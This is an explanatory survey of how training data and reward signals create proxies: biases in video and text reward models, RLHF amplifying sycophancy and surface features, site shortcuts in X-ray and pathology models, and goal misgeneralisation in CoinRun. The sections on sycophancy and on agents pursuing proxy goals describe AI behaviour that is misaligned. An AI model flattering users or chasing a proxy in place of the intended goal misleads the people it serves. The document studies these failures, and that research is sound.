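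There is much less evidence that any reward model actually relies on generator identity. Li and colleagues compared how often each VBench-2.0 generator wins according to people and according to VideoReward, a reward model trained on human preferences:

| Generator | In VideoReward's training data | Win rate according to people | Win rate according to VideoReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling | Yes, in other versions | 64.6% | 70.9% |
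| Sora | No | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| HunyuanVideo | No | 47.6% | 41.1% |
| CogVideo | Yes | 28.1% | 40.9% |

VideoReward overrates the two generators from its training data and underrates the other two. The win rate it gives CogVideo is also close to CogVideo's 44.8% win rate in that data. Li and colleagues conclude that VideoReward carries over a ranking of generators from training, but they acknowledge that this pattern would arise by chance one time in eight.

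Inaccurate judgements could also explain part of this. A reward model that guesses gives every generator a win rate of about 50%, which would lower Sora's and raise CogVideo's. Those are the two largest deviations in the table, and VideoReward does little better than guessing on this benchmark. Guessing would not explain the figures for Kling and HunyuanVideo, which moved away from 50%. An inherited ranking is plausible, but four generators are too few to establish it.

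IsoVRBench avoids the problem with counterfactual pairs, in which the second video differs from the first in one chosen respect. For one type of pair, the researchers cut a video into six segments and reordered them, which leaves the generator and every frame unchanged. People preferred the original in all 45 pairs they judged, while the best reward model preferred it 60.8% of the time. UnifiedReward-Flex-9B preferred it only 47.7% of the time, but was right 88.2% of the time when a smaller generator had made the second video from the same prompt. The nine reward models' ranking on that easier task exactly matched their ranking on GenAI-Bench, but none of the published benchmarks predicted which models would do well on reordered videos.

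Li and colleagues also trained a reward model on 160,000 such pairs. In most pairs, both videos came from the same generator, and none of the pairs had a human label. The model scored 60.1% on a larger set of VBench-2.0 comparisons, against 56.3% for VideoReward, but did somewhat worse than VideoReward on three other benchmarks. They then used each reward model to train a video generator. People preferred the generator trained with the new reward model in 56.2% of 240 judgements, just under two standard errors above an even split. The true uncertainty is greater because the judgements covered only 80 prompts, three times each.

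### Reward models that favour their own family

A reward model for text is usually built from a language model, and this origin can bias it towards certain authors regardless of the preference data. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models favour text from the language model they were built from. A high score for that model's answers wouldn't be enough to show bias, because the answers might be better. The researchers therefore had eight language models answer 977 prompts, and compared how reward models built from different language models ranked the same answers. If Llama's answers rank high only because they are good, reward models built from Llama and from Qwen should rank them equally high.

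Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu all ranked their own family's answers slightly higher than other reward models did, a statistically significant difference. Reward models trained on a preference dataset that included Tulu's outputs also ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models trained on another dataset did. The family bias remained among reward models trained on the same data, so the preference data cannot be its only cause.

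A reward model can favour answers from related models without recognising them, because models that share most of their training may have learned similar standards of good writing. Either way, a benchmark with answers from a single family would give that family's reward models an advantage. Malik and colleagues therefore drew the answers in most parts of their benchmark from a varied pool of language models.

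## Small imbalances in preference data and what reward models make of them

Reward models can also favour surface features of an answer, such as its length or its use of bullet points, regardless of who wrote it. The people who compare answers may slightly prefer answers with the feature, or the feature may be more common in the better answers. Either way, the preference data contains a small imbalance, which training can turn into a strong bias.

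### From pairs of answers to a score

A reward model takes a prompt and one answer and produces a score, *r*. The usual way to train it on preference data is the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two answers' scores into a probability:

*P*(A beats B) = σ(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

If a reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that people prefer either one. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of three raises it to 95%. The loss for a pair is the negative natural log of the probability assigned to the answer people chose. Training is therefore logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. The comparisons leave the scores of answers unlike those in the data largely undetermined.

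Suppose that when only one of two answers contains a list, people choose that answer 65.5% of the time, and that lists are otherwise unrelated to quality. A reward model that fits these preferences exactly gives answers with lists a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64 points.

Developers then train another model, called the policy, to produce answers with high scores, and add a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the known formula for the ideal result,

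π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π<sub>base</sub>(*y* | *x*) × e<sup>*βr*(*x*, *y*)</sup>,

where π<sub>base</sub> is the starting model, *x* is the prompt, *y* is an answer, and a larger *β* means a weaker penalty. If the list bonus is independent of the rest of the score, it multiplies the odds of a list by e<sup>0.64*β*</sup>. A starting model that uses lists in 30% of its answers ends up using them in 45% when *β* is 1 and in 91% when *β* is 5. The reward model in this example is exactly right about how much people like lists, yet the policy uses them almost all the time.

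Any errors in the reward model worsen the problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites synthetic experiments in which a larger "gold" reward model stood in for people's real preferences. During training, the policy's score from the ordinary reward model kept rising after its gold score began to fall.

### Five surface features

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured how much reward models depend on five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. By vagueness they mean making many general claims instead of a few specific ones. These features often occur together, so a simple correlation could confuse one with another. The researchers therefore made counterfactual pairs by rewriting each answer twice:

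1. GPT-4o answers a question.
2. It rewrites the answer to add one feature, such as jargon, and to change as little else as possible.
3. It rewrites that version again to take the feature out.
4. The researchers compare the two rewrites and leave the original aside.

Rewriting also changes an answer in ways nobody asked for. Since both answers in the pair are rewrites, these changes should largely cancel out.

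Three people judged each of the 100 pairs for each feature, and the majority decided. For vagueness, the judges were three of the researchers, because the questions required expert knowledge. The team tested four reward models, all trained on a public preference collection called Skywork, and three chatbots acting as judges.

They calculated two rates. The skew rate is the share of the *N* pairs in which the version with the feature gets the higher score:

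skew rate = (1/*N*) × number of pairs with *r*(with feature) > *r*(without).

Here "skew" describes a model's choices, not the make-up of a dataset. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's. Random choices would give a rate of about 50%. A model can match people's skew rate and still disagree with them about individual pairs. For example, the reward models preferred flattering answers about as often as people did, but their miscalibration rate for flattery was 40.6%.

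Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. Where only one answer was structured as a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. In the counterfactual pairs, the models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time. This gap may come from the different kinds of pairs rather than from the models exaggerating a mild human preference. Answers in a training pair differ in many ways, any of which can outweigh the formatting, while answers in a counterfactual pair differ in nearly nothing but structure. People shown the counterfactual pairs preferred the structured version about as often as the reward models did, and structure had the lowest miscalibration of the five features, at roughly 15%.

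The skew rate also does not measure how far apart the scores are. A reward model that gave lists the accurate bonus of 0.64 points would prefer the list in every pair that differed in nothing else, so the gap between 65.5% and 89.5% does not prove amplification.

Jargon is a better example of a learned proxy. In training pairs where only one answer contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. In counterfactual pairs, where jargon was nearly the only difference, they chose the answer with it 20.9% of the time, so jargon in the training data probably came with other merits, such as expertise. The reward models chose the answer with jargon in 47.5% of the counterfactual pairs. They also chose the longer version in 60.1%, compared with 33.7% for people.

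The strongest evidence comes from correlations across all five features. In the counterfactual pairs, the reward models tended to choose the response with more of a feature (mean correlation +0.36), while people slightly tended to choose the one with less (−0.12). The objections to the structure comparison don't apply here, because the two figures describe the same kind of pairs and have opposite signs.

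It is less clear that the imbalance in the training data caused this. People's choices correlated with length about as much in the training sample as in the counterfactual pairs, where they usually preferred the shorter answer. Something else may explain why the reward models score long answers higher, such as the language models they were built from. Retraining a reward model on the same data without the imbalances would help separate these causes, but Bharadwaj and colleagues did not try it.

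### Adding pairs that penalise the proxy

They did try a repair. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on the results. In every new pair, the answer with the feature is the worse one. With 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The average hides large differences between the features:

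| Feature | Change in skew rate, in points | Change in miscalibration, in points | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are statistically significant. The method teaches a reward model to penalize a feature everywhere, which suits structure poorly because people often like it. In the new pairs, only the rejected answer is a GPT-4o rewrite, so the reward model could also learn to penalize signs of GPT-4o rewriting. That proxy cannot have produced the improvements in the table, because both answers in each test pair are GPT-4o rewrites.

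This repair requires somebody to name the unwanted feature first. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduced Crome, a method that starts instead from the qualities a good answer should have. A language model lists those qualities for a question, such as accuracy and relevance, and then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. Each rewrite and its original form a training pair in which the better answer is known.

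Improving an answer can also change its surface, since a clearer explanation may be longer. Crome therefore reuses the same two answers with an unrelated question, which neither of them addresses, and labels the pair a tie. If Δ is the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is

−½ [ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)],

which is smallest when the scores are equal. A reward model that gives points for length alone is penalised on these pairs.

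Bradley–Terry reward models built from Gemma-2-9B reached 79.1% accuracy on RewardBench after ordinary training, 83.5% with an earlier augmentation method called RRM, and 85.5% with Crome. Crome's advantage over RRM was largest on safety questions (84.1% against 73.1%), but Crome did worse on the hardest chat questions (65.8% against 69.2%). The version of Crome that compares two answers directly was also more robust to 21 of 23 kinds of changes that should not matter, such as paraphrases and irrelevant comments.

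Srivastava and colleagues then used the reward models to pick the best of *N* answers from a language model, and asked GPT-4 to compare the picks. Crome's lead over the ordinary reward model grew from 14 percentage points with 4 answers to 23 points with 32, because ties fell from 58% to 33%. Among comparisons with a winner, Crome won 67% in both cases, so its relative advantage did not grow. Srivastava and colleagues nevertheless take such gains as a sign that Crome resists rare proxies, which are more likely to turn up among many answers. The method also relies on a language model to identify what makes an answer good, and the training data would label any proxy it included as part of quality.

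### Reading a preference dataset before training

An alternative is to search the preference data for imbalances before training on it. Two 2026 studies do this with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that represent another model's internal numbers as a combination of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as refusing a request.

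In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied an autoencoder to seven preference datasets. They represented each answer in a pair as a list of numbers, subtracted one list from the other, and trained the autoencoder on the differences. A language model described each feature the autoencoder found from examples, and a second one checked the descriptions on other pairs. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after accounting for length.

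The researchers distinguish what a dataset can measure from what its labels express. If both answers in every pair are equally formal, the dataset cannot show whether annotators prefer formality. The labels can also express a preference that nobody should generalise. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Most of the annotators were politically centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggest that they found the topic irrelevant to the questions. A reward model could learn to penalise mentions of sustainability even where they are relevant.

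On LMArena, a website where users vote between chatbots, refusing a request lowered the chance of winning by 31 percentage points. To test this finding, Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the votes. It picked the right answer in only 8.9% of the safety cases in RewardBench 2, compared with 25% for guessing. After they reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss elsewhere. The votes in those pairs had evidently made the reward model unsafe. But the features together captured only about two thirds of what an ordinary reward model could learn about people's choices, so this kind of search can miss other imbalances.

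Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, went on to train language models on the data and check what changed. They studied Dolci, a public preference dataset, with the following procedure:

1. Run a sparse autoencoder over both answers in every pair, and group features that tend to be active together into concepts.
2. Group the pairs by the concepts present in either answer, ignoring which answer was the preferred one.
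3. Within each group, measure how much more often a concept appears in chosen answers than in rejected ones.
4. Subtract the same measure for the rest of the dataset, which removes general differences such as chosen answers being longer.
5. Keep only results that have the same sign in two separate halves of the data.

Ignoring the labels in the second step matters because grouping pairs by which side contains a concept would create the difference that the next step measures. In another version, the researchers grouped pairs by prompt to find preferences that apply only to certain requests.

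The search found pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request. On physics questions, the preferred answers tended to go along with the user's speculations. In other groups, they tended to include links on sensitive topics, provide questionable fan fiction, or identify which benchmark a question came from. Many of the prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data.

To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model, and compared its answers before and after. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much each concept changed (*R*² = 0.9), or 58% when the pairs were grouped by prompt. However, the prompts came from Dolci, and the same autoencoder supplied both the predictions and the measurements. In standard safety tests, which are a more independent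 check, four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters all complied with harmful requests more often after training on Dolci.

The researchers also created imbalances on purpose. They chose a trait, rewrote 5% of the example answers from an earlier stage of training to show it, and replaced 5% of the preference pairs with ones in which only the preferred answer showed it. When the trait was a fondness for goblins, the model mentioned goblins in half its answers to a set of standard test questions. Because the researchers changed both stages, this experiment doesn't show what the preference pairs would have done alone.

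A team that finds an imbalance may still be unable to correct its effects. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress the four prompt-specific behaviours, only the drop in invented links was statistically significant. Training on Dolci barely changed general sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Sycophancy was already high before that stage, so a search of the preference data could not have found its source.

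### From the labels to the model people use

Shapira and colleagues traced sycophancy through the whole process mathematically. If *p* is the share of the starting model's answers that endorse a user's false belief, then for weak optimisation

change in *p* ≈ *β* × *p*(1 − *p*) × (mean score of agreeing answers − mean score of correcting ones).

A model that nearly always corrects the user will change little, because *p*(1 − *p*) is then close to zero. For other models, the direction of change depends on the gap between the mean scores of agreeing and correcting answers. Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer can create this gap, and its sign depends on the average log-odds of people's choices, not on how often agreement wins. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of comparison, and people choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine of them and 1% of the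 time in the tenth. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so a reward model that fits these choices exactly gives correcting answers the higher mean score. The kind of answer that wins more often, as structured answers do at 65.5%, can therefore have the lower mean score.

Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score answers to many questions in which the user suggested something false. Each question had 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher mean score on 30 to 40% of the questions. When a reward model picked the best of *N* answers to those questions, sycophancy rose with *N*, while on the other questions it fell. This supports the claim that biased scores lead to sycophantic behaviour. They did not train a reward model on biased labels, so the claim that biased labels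 lead to biased scores rests on their proof, which assumes unlimited data.

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested widely used models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, and found odd behaviour such as rejecting true facts when a question has a particular format. They attribute many of these failures to imbalanced or underspecified chunks of training data, each meant to teach one behaviour.

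OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the most detailed case, although the imbalance was in a reward signal and not in people's labels. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses.

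The habit then spread beyond the setting where OpenAI had rewarded it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI also found many examples containing the words in the data for fine-tuning GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which a model's rewarded answers become training examples that strengthen the habit. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor, even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

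## Hospitals, backgrounds and other settings as proxies

Most datasets combine examples from several places, and the places usually differ in how common each label is. A hospital that X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable scanner produces images that look different from a clinic's and show disease more often. Most photos of water birds have water in the background. In both cases the setting predicts the label, so a model can use it as a proxy.

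### Pneumonia at two hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients. Its labels were also broader, counting pneumonia even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

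The researchers trained a network on images from Mount Sinai and NIH, with different patients in the training and test sets. The AUC was 0.931 on the two hospitals' combined test images but 0.815 on images from Indiana. It was also lower on each training hospital's test images alone, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

The combined score is higher because AUC compares random pairs of positive and negative cases, and most of these pairs contain one image from each hospital. Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the pneumonia cases but only 20.1% of the other images. The positive case is therefore from Mount Sinai and the negative one from NIH in 73.1% of pairs (0.915 × 0.799). A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of these right. It ties on the 25.2% of pairs that come from a single hospital, which gives an AUC of about 0.857. Zech and colleagues calculated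 0.861 for such a rule on their test set.

Now suppose that a model ranks the hospitals in this way, but orders the images within each hospital as well as the network did. Its AUC would be

0.731 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 = 0.929,

which is almost exactly the network's 0.931. Moderate skill at detecting pneumonia, together with recognition of the hospital, is enough to explain the high score.

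A second network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One cue was the metal marker that technicians place in a corner to show left or right. Cropping it out would not have helped much, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

Even a single hospital can contain such proxies. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from its emergency department scans without error, and pneumonia was more common among inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images had inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

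To test whether differences in prevalence caused the problem, they built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. Overall prevalence was always 5%, but its distribution between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC on the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
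| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The gap between the two AUCs was statistically significant for every dataset except the balanced one. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the differences within the last column may be partly due to chance.

### COVID-19 images from separate collections

In 2020, many teams trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). They used 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites, and negative images drawn from the 112,120 in the NIH collection. Any consistent difference between the collections, such as arrows added for publication, therefore predicted the label.

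The models did well on held-out images from the same collections, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers expected fewer proxies in a dataset whose positive and negative images both came from that region. But models trained on it also did well on its test images and poorly on the first dataset. Its positive images came from several hospitals and its negative images from a single hospital, in different years.

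DeGrave and colleagues also considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models showed the same drop, so model complexity was probably not the cause. The drop also remained when the researchers counted only images in which a radiologist had noted visible signs in the lungs, so the inclusion of Spanish patients who had tested positive without such signs doesn't fully explain it.

They then swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. This multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. These figures come from one pair of images, so they don't show how often a marker determines the prediction.

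A test at a new hospital can miss proxies that work there too. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and either may be associated with COVID-19 in many hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that signs of disease account for only a minority of their models' performance. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the rest came from such proxies.

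Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports a recommendation that each institution supply both positive and negative cases. Careful curation may also help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other proxies.

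### Pathology models pretrained on many slides

Developers now often start from a foundation model pretrained on a large collection of unlabelled images. In pathology, these are images of tissue slides, whose appearance depends on each medical centre's stains and scanners. Pretraining favours features that capture recurring patterns, whether those patterns come from the tissue or the scanner.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten public models and found that their features predicted the medical centre more accurately than the cancer type. When classifiers built on these features got the cancer type wrong, it was typically because the image resembled images of other cancer types from the same centre.

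In July 2026, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, compared 20 models. For each image, they found the five most similar images of the same tissue class from other centres, and the five most similar images of a different class from the same centre. If the mean distances to these two sets are *d*<sub>tissue</sub> and *d*<sub>centre</sub>, the image's margin is

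(*d*<sub>centre</sub> − *d*<sub>tissue</sub>) / (*d*<sub>centre</sub> + *d*<sub>tissue</sub>).

A positive margin means the tissue class affects the model's features more than the centre does. With a margin of 0.20, same-centre images are 1.5 times as far away as same-tissue ones. With −0.44, same-tissue images are about 2.6 times as far away as same-centre ones.

On 20,400 image tiles showing tumour or normal tissue, the median margin ranged from −0.44 to 0.20. It was positive for 13 of the 20 models, but every model had some images with negative margins. The table compares related models, along with DINOv2-B, a model pretrained on ordinary photographs:

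| Model | Accuracy at naming the centre | Median margin | Images with a margin of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | 94.4% | 0.16 | 22.1% |
| Virchow2 | 95.7% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| Phikon | 100.0% | −0.20 | 90.5% |
| Phikon-v2 | 99.9% | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-B | 99.9% | −0.09 | 73.7% |
| Hibou-L | 100.0% | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| H-optimus-0 | 96.5% | 0.05 | 31.5% |
| H0-mini | 92.6% | 0.17 | 18.0% |
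| DINOv2-B | 91.2% | 0.05 | 34.5% |

Larger models are not consistently better. Hibou-L has a much lower margin than the smaller Hibou-B, and H0-mini has a higher margin than H-optimus-0, the larger model it was derived from. DINOv2-B has a higher median than 11 of the 20 pathology models, although it is the least accurate at telling tumour from normal tissue.

More training data seems to help. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 across 20 models between the amount of training data and robustness to differences between medical centres. The models also differ in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that more data made them more robust. None was fully robust, and correcting both the stain colours and the features still left a drop in performance between centres.

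These margins also help predict how much accuracy is lost in later training. Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each model's features while making the centre increasingly predictive of the label, and models with higher margins lost less accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 on three benchmarks when the test images came from centres in the training data, and 0.64 to 0.85 when they came from new centres.

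### Predicting the source

Naming the centre is an example of source prediction, an audit that tests whether items contain cues to where they came from:

1. Take the same number of items from each source and set some aside for testing. If a person supplied several items, keep them together.
2. Train a classifier to name the source of each item.
3. Compare its accuracy on the test items with chance.
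4. As a control, repeat the procedure with random subsets of a single source.

In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) applied this idea to YFCC, CC and DataComp, three collections of web images intended to be large and varied. They trained a network on a million images from each. It correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. Twenty machine learning researchers averaged 45.4%, even with unlimited time to look through the labelled training images.

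When Liu and He reduced all the images to 32 × 32 pixels, the network was still right 68.4% of the time, so it was not relying only on fine technical traces such as image compression. As a control, they divided YFCC at random into three subsets. A network could memorise which subset each training image belonged to if there were few enough images, but its accuracy on new images was about 33%, which is chance level. The 84.7% accuracy therefore reflects real differences between the collections.

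The collections' size and variety did not remove these differences. Accuracy was lowest, at 62.8%, for a combination that included DataComp and LAION, which both come from the same archive of web pages. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4% on the original three collections, so a model does not need to be large to detect the source.

Like a partial-input baseline, source prediction shows that a cue exists, but not that a model trained for another task uses it. A diagnostic model benefits from recognising the source only if the source helps predict the diagnosis. In the chest X-ray example, the hospitals' images presumably looked just as distinctive in the balanced dataset, but the network trained on it did about equally well in Indiana.

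After testing whether a classifier can identify the source, a team can tabulate how common each label is at each source. If the classifier can identify the source and the label rates differ widely, the next step is to calculate how well the source alone predicts the label, as Zech and colleagues did. This calculation is a partial-input baseline that uses only the source, so the team still has to test the model itself.

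### Accuracy by label and setting

Worst-group accuracy is one such test. It divides the test items by label and setting, calculates the accuracy in each group, and reports the lowest. Researchers often use it with Waterbirds, the images of birds on artificially chosen backgrounds. Suppose a classifier gets these results on 1,000 images:

| Bird | Background | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
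| Land bird | Land | 570 | 564 | 98.9% |
| Water bird | Water | 380 | 372 | 97.9% |
| Land bird | Water | 30 | 9 | 30.0% |
| Water bird | Land | 20 | 5 | 25.0% |
| All | | 1,000 | 950 | 95.0% |

The average accuracy is 95%, but the worst-group accuracy is 25%. A rule based only on the background would also average 95%, with 0% in the worst group. The average is high because 950 of the 1,000 images show the usual combination of bird and background.

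The result for the worst group is also the least certain, because it rests on only 20 images. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 47%. Dividing the data into many small groups also tends to make the lowest score too low, because each score is noisy. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of 20 groups of 20 images, there is a 59% chance that at least one group will score 75% or less.

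The audit also requires test items for every combination of label and setting. The first COVID-19 dataset had no negative images from the publications and no positive ones from NIH. Two of its four groups were therefore empty, which made it impossible to calculate a meaningful worst-group accuracy.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, investigated which parts of a network are responsible for such failures. They trained one version of a network on Waterbirds images with random backgrounds and another on images whose backgrounds nearly always matched the bird. On test images with random backgrounds, ResNet-18 had an error rate of 2.1% when trained on random backgrounds and 18.2% when trained on matching ones. They then trained versions in which some layers learned from the random backgrounds and others from the matching ones. No single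 block of layers explained the increase in error. The earlier and middle blocks contributed mostly by encoding the proxy, while the last block accounted for most of the loss of useful information about the bird. The general pattern was the same for watermarks and for hair colour in celebrity portraits, but the layers that encoded the proxy varied with the dataset and the type of network, so retraining the same few layers is unlikely to work as a general remedy.

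### Comparing people of the same age

A proxy such as age has too many values for a simple table of groups, so matched evaluation pairs each case with a control who has a similar value of the proxy. The same method works for sites, by comparing patients only with healthy people from the same hospital. In the pneumonia study, the lower AUCs within each hospital came from such comparisons.

*Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (Kafentzis and Arvaniti, August 2026) applied matched evaluation to recordings of people holding a vowel. The dataset has 1,246 recordings from 30 people with the lung disease COPD and 38 without it. The dataset's original publication gives the two groups' mean ages as 72.04 and 72.13, but those figures appear to average over recordings, and one healthy 80-year-old supplied 306 of the recordings. When each person is counted once, the patients are 7.7 years older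 on average, so the uneven number of recordings per person had hidden an association between age and disease.

Kafentzis and Arvaniti left out this participant and proceeded as follows:

1. Train models on some participants and score the others, combining each person's recordings into one score.
2. Take the patients in random order, and pair each with the unused healthy participant closest in age, up to two years apart. Discard anyone without a match.
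3. Check that age itself has an AUC near 0.5 in the matched group.
4. Calculate the models' AUCs for the same people, and repeat the matching 2,000 times.

The third step is necessary because two groups can have the same mean age but different spreads, which a model could exploit. Matching left about 24 pairs. Within them, age had an AUC of 0.510 and gender 0.479. The models' scores changed as follows:

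| Information given to the model | AUC, all participants | AUC, matched by age |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.709 | 0.531 |
| 49 voice features | 0.696 | 0.717 |
| Voice features and gender | 0.702 | 0.682 |
| Voice features, gender and age | 0.712 | 0.626 |

Before matching, it was unclear whether the voice features detected anything besides age. After matching, the age model's performance dropped almost to chance, while the voice model's did not. The 95% interval for the voice model is wide, from 0.552 to 0.859, but it excludes 0.5.

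Including age in training seems to have made the models worse at using the voice. This fits the earlier finding that an easy proxy can slow learning of the intended rule. With only 24 pairs, the difference between any two models is uncertain. But on average, models trained without age did better in the matched groups under all three learning methods that Kafentzis and Arvaniti tried.

Matching on age does not remove other proxies. Participants made the recordings on their own smartphones, and the patients may have used different phones or rooms from the healthy group. Kafentzis and Arvaniti could not check this, because the dataset they received contains only computed features and no information about recording conditions.

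## Wrong goals learned from narrow environments and fine-tuning data

A classifier that relies on a proxy gives wrong answers, but an agent, a system that acts, such as a game-playing program, can adopt a proxy as its goal and pursue it skilfully. Developers usually train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward for certain outcomes, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. The environments replace the labelled dataset and can be skewed in the same ways.

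### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The researchers trained it on 100,000 computer-generated levels with varied layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

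They call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains capable in a new environment but earns little reward, because it acts as if it were pursuing something else. This differs from a mistake in the reward, since the reward for the coin was exactly what the designers wanted. It also differs from a loss of skill, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. To separate goal misgeneralisation from a loss of skill formally, Langosco and colleagues compare two probabilities for the agent's path *τ*. Behaviour counts as goal-directed if

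*p*<sub>agent</sub>(*τ*) > *p*<sub>device</sub>(*τ*),

where the first assumes that the agent is heading for some goal and the second that it follows a fixed table of reactions. The comparison worked on artificial paths in a small grid, but they acknowledge that it is impractical in large environments. The definition describes behaviour only, so unlike proxy alignment it does not require the agent to contain an internal objective.

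An agent that always runs right will pick up some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained this way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Without the baseline, 59% would look like partial success at finding coins. The small difference between the agents may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding hazards.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents miss far fewer coins in the test levels, and larger shares helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) instead spread the coin positions evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level during training, which was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in a level. But in a maze where the agent had to find cheese in the upper right corner, it kept using location as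 a proxy until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large, so the 2% figure is specific to CoinRun.

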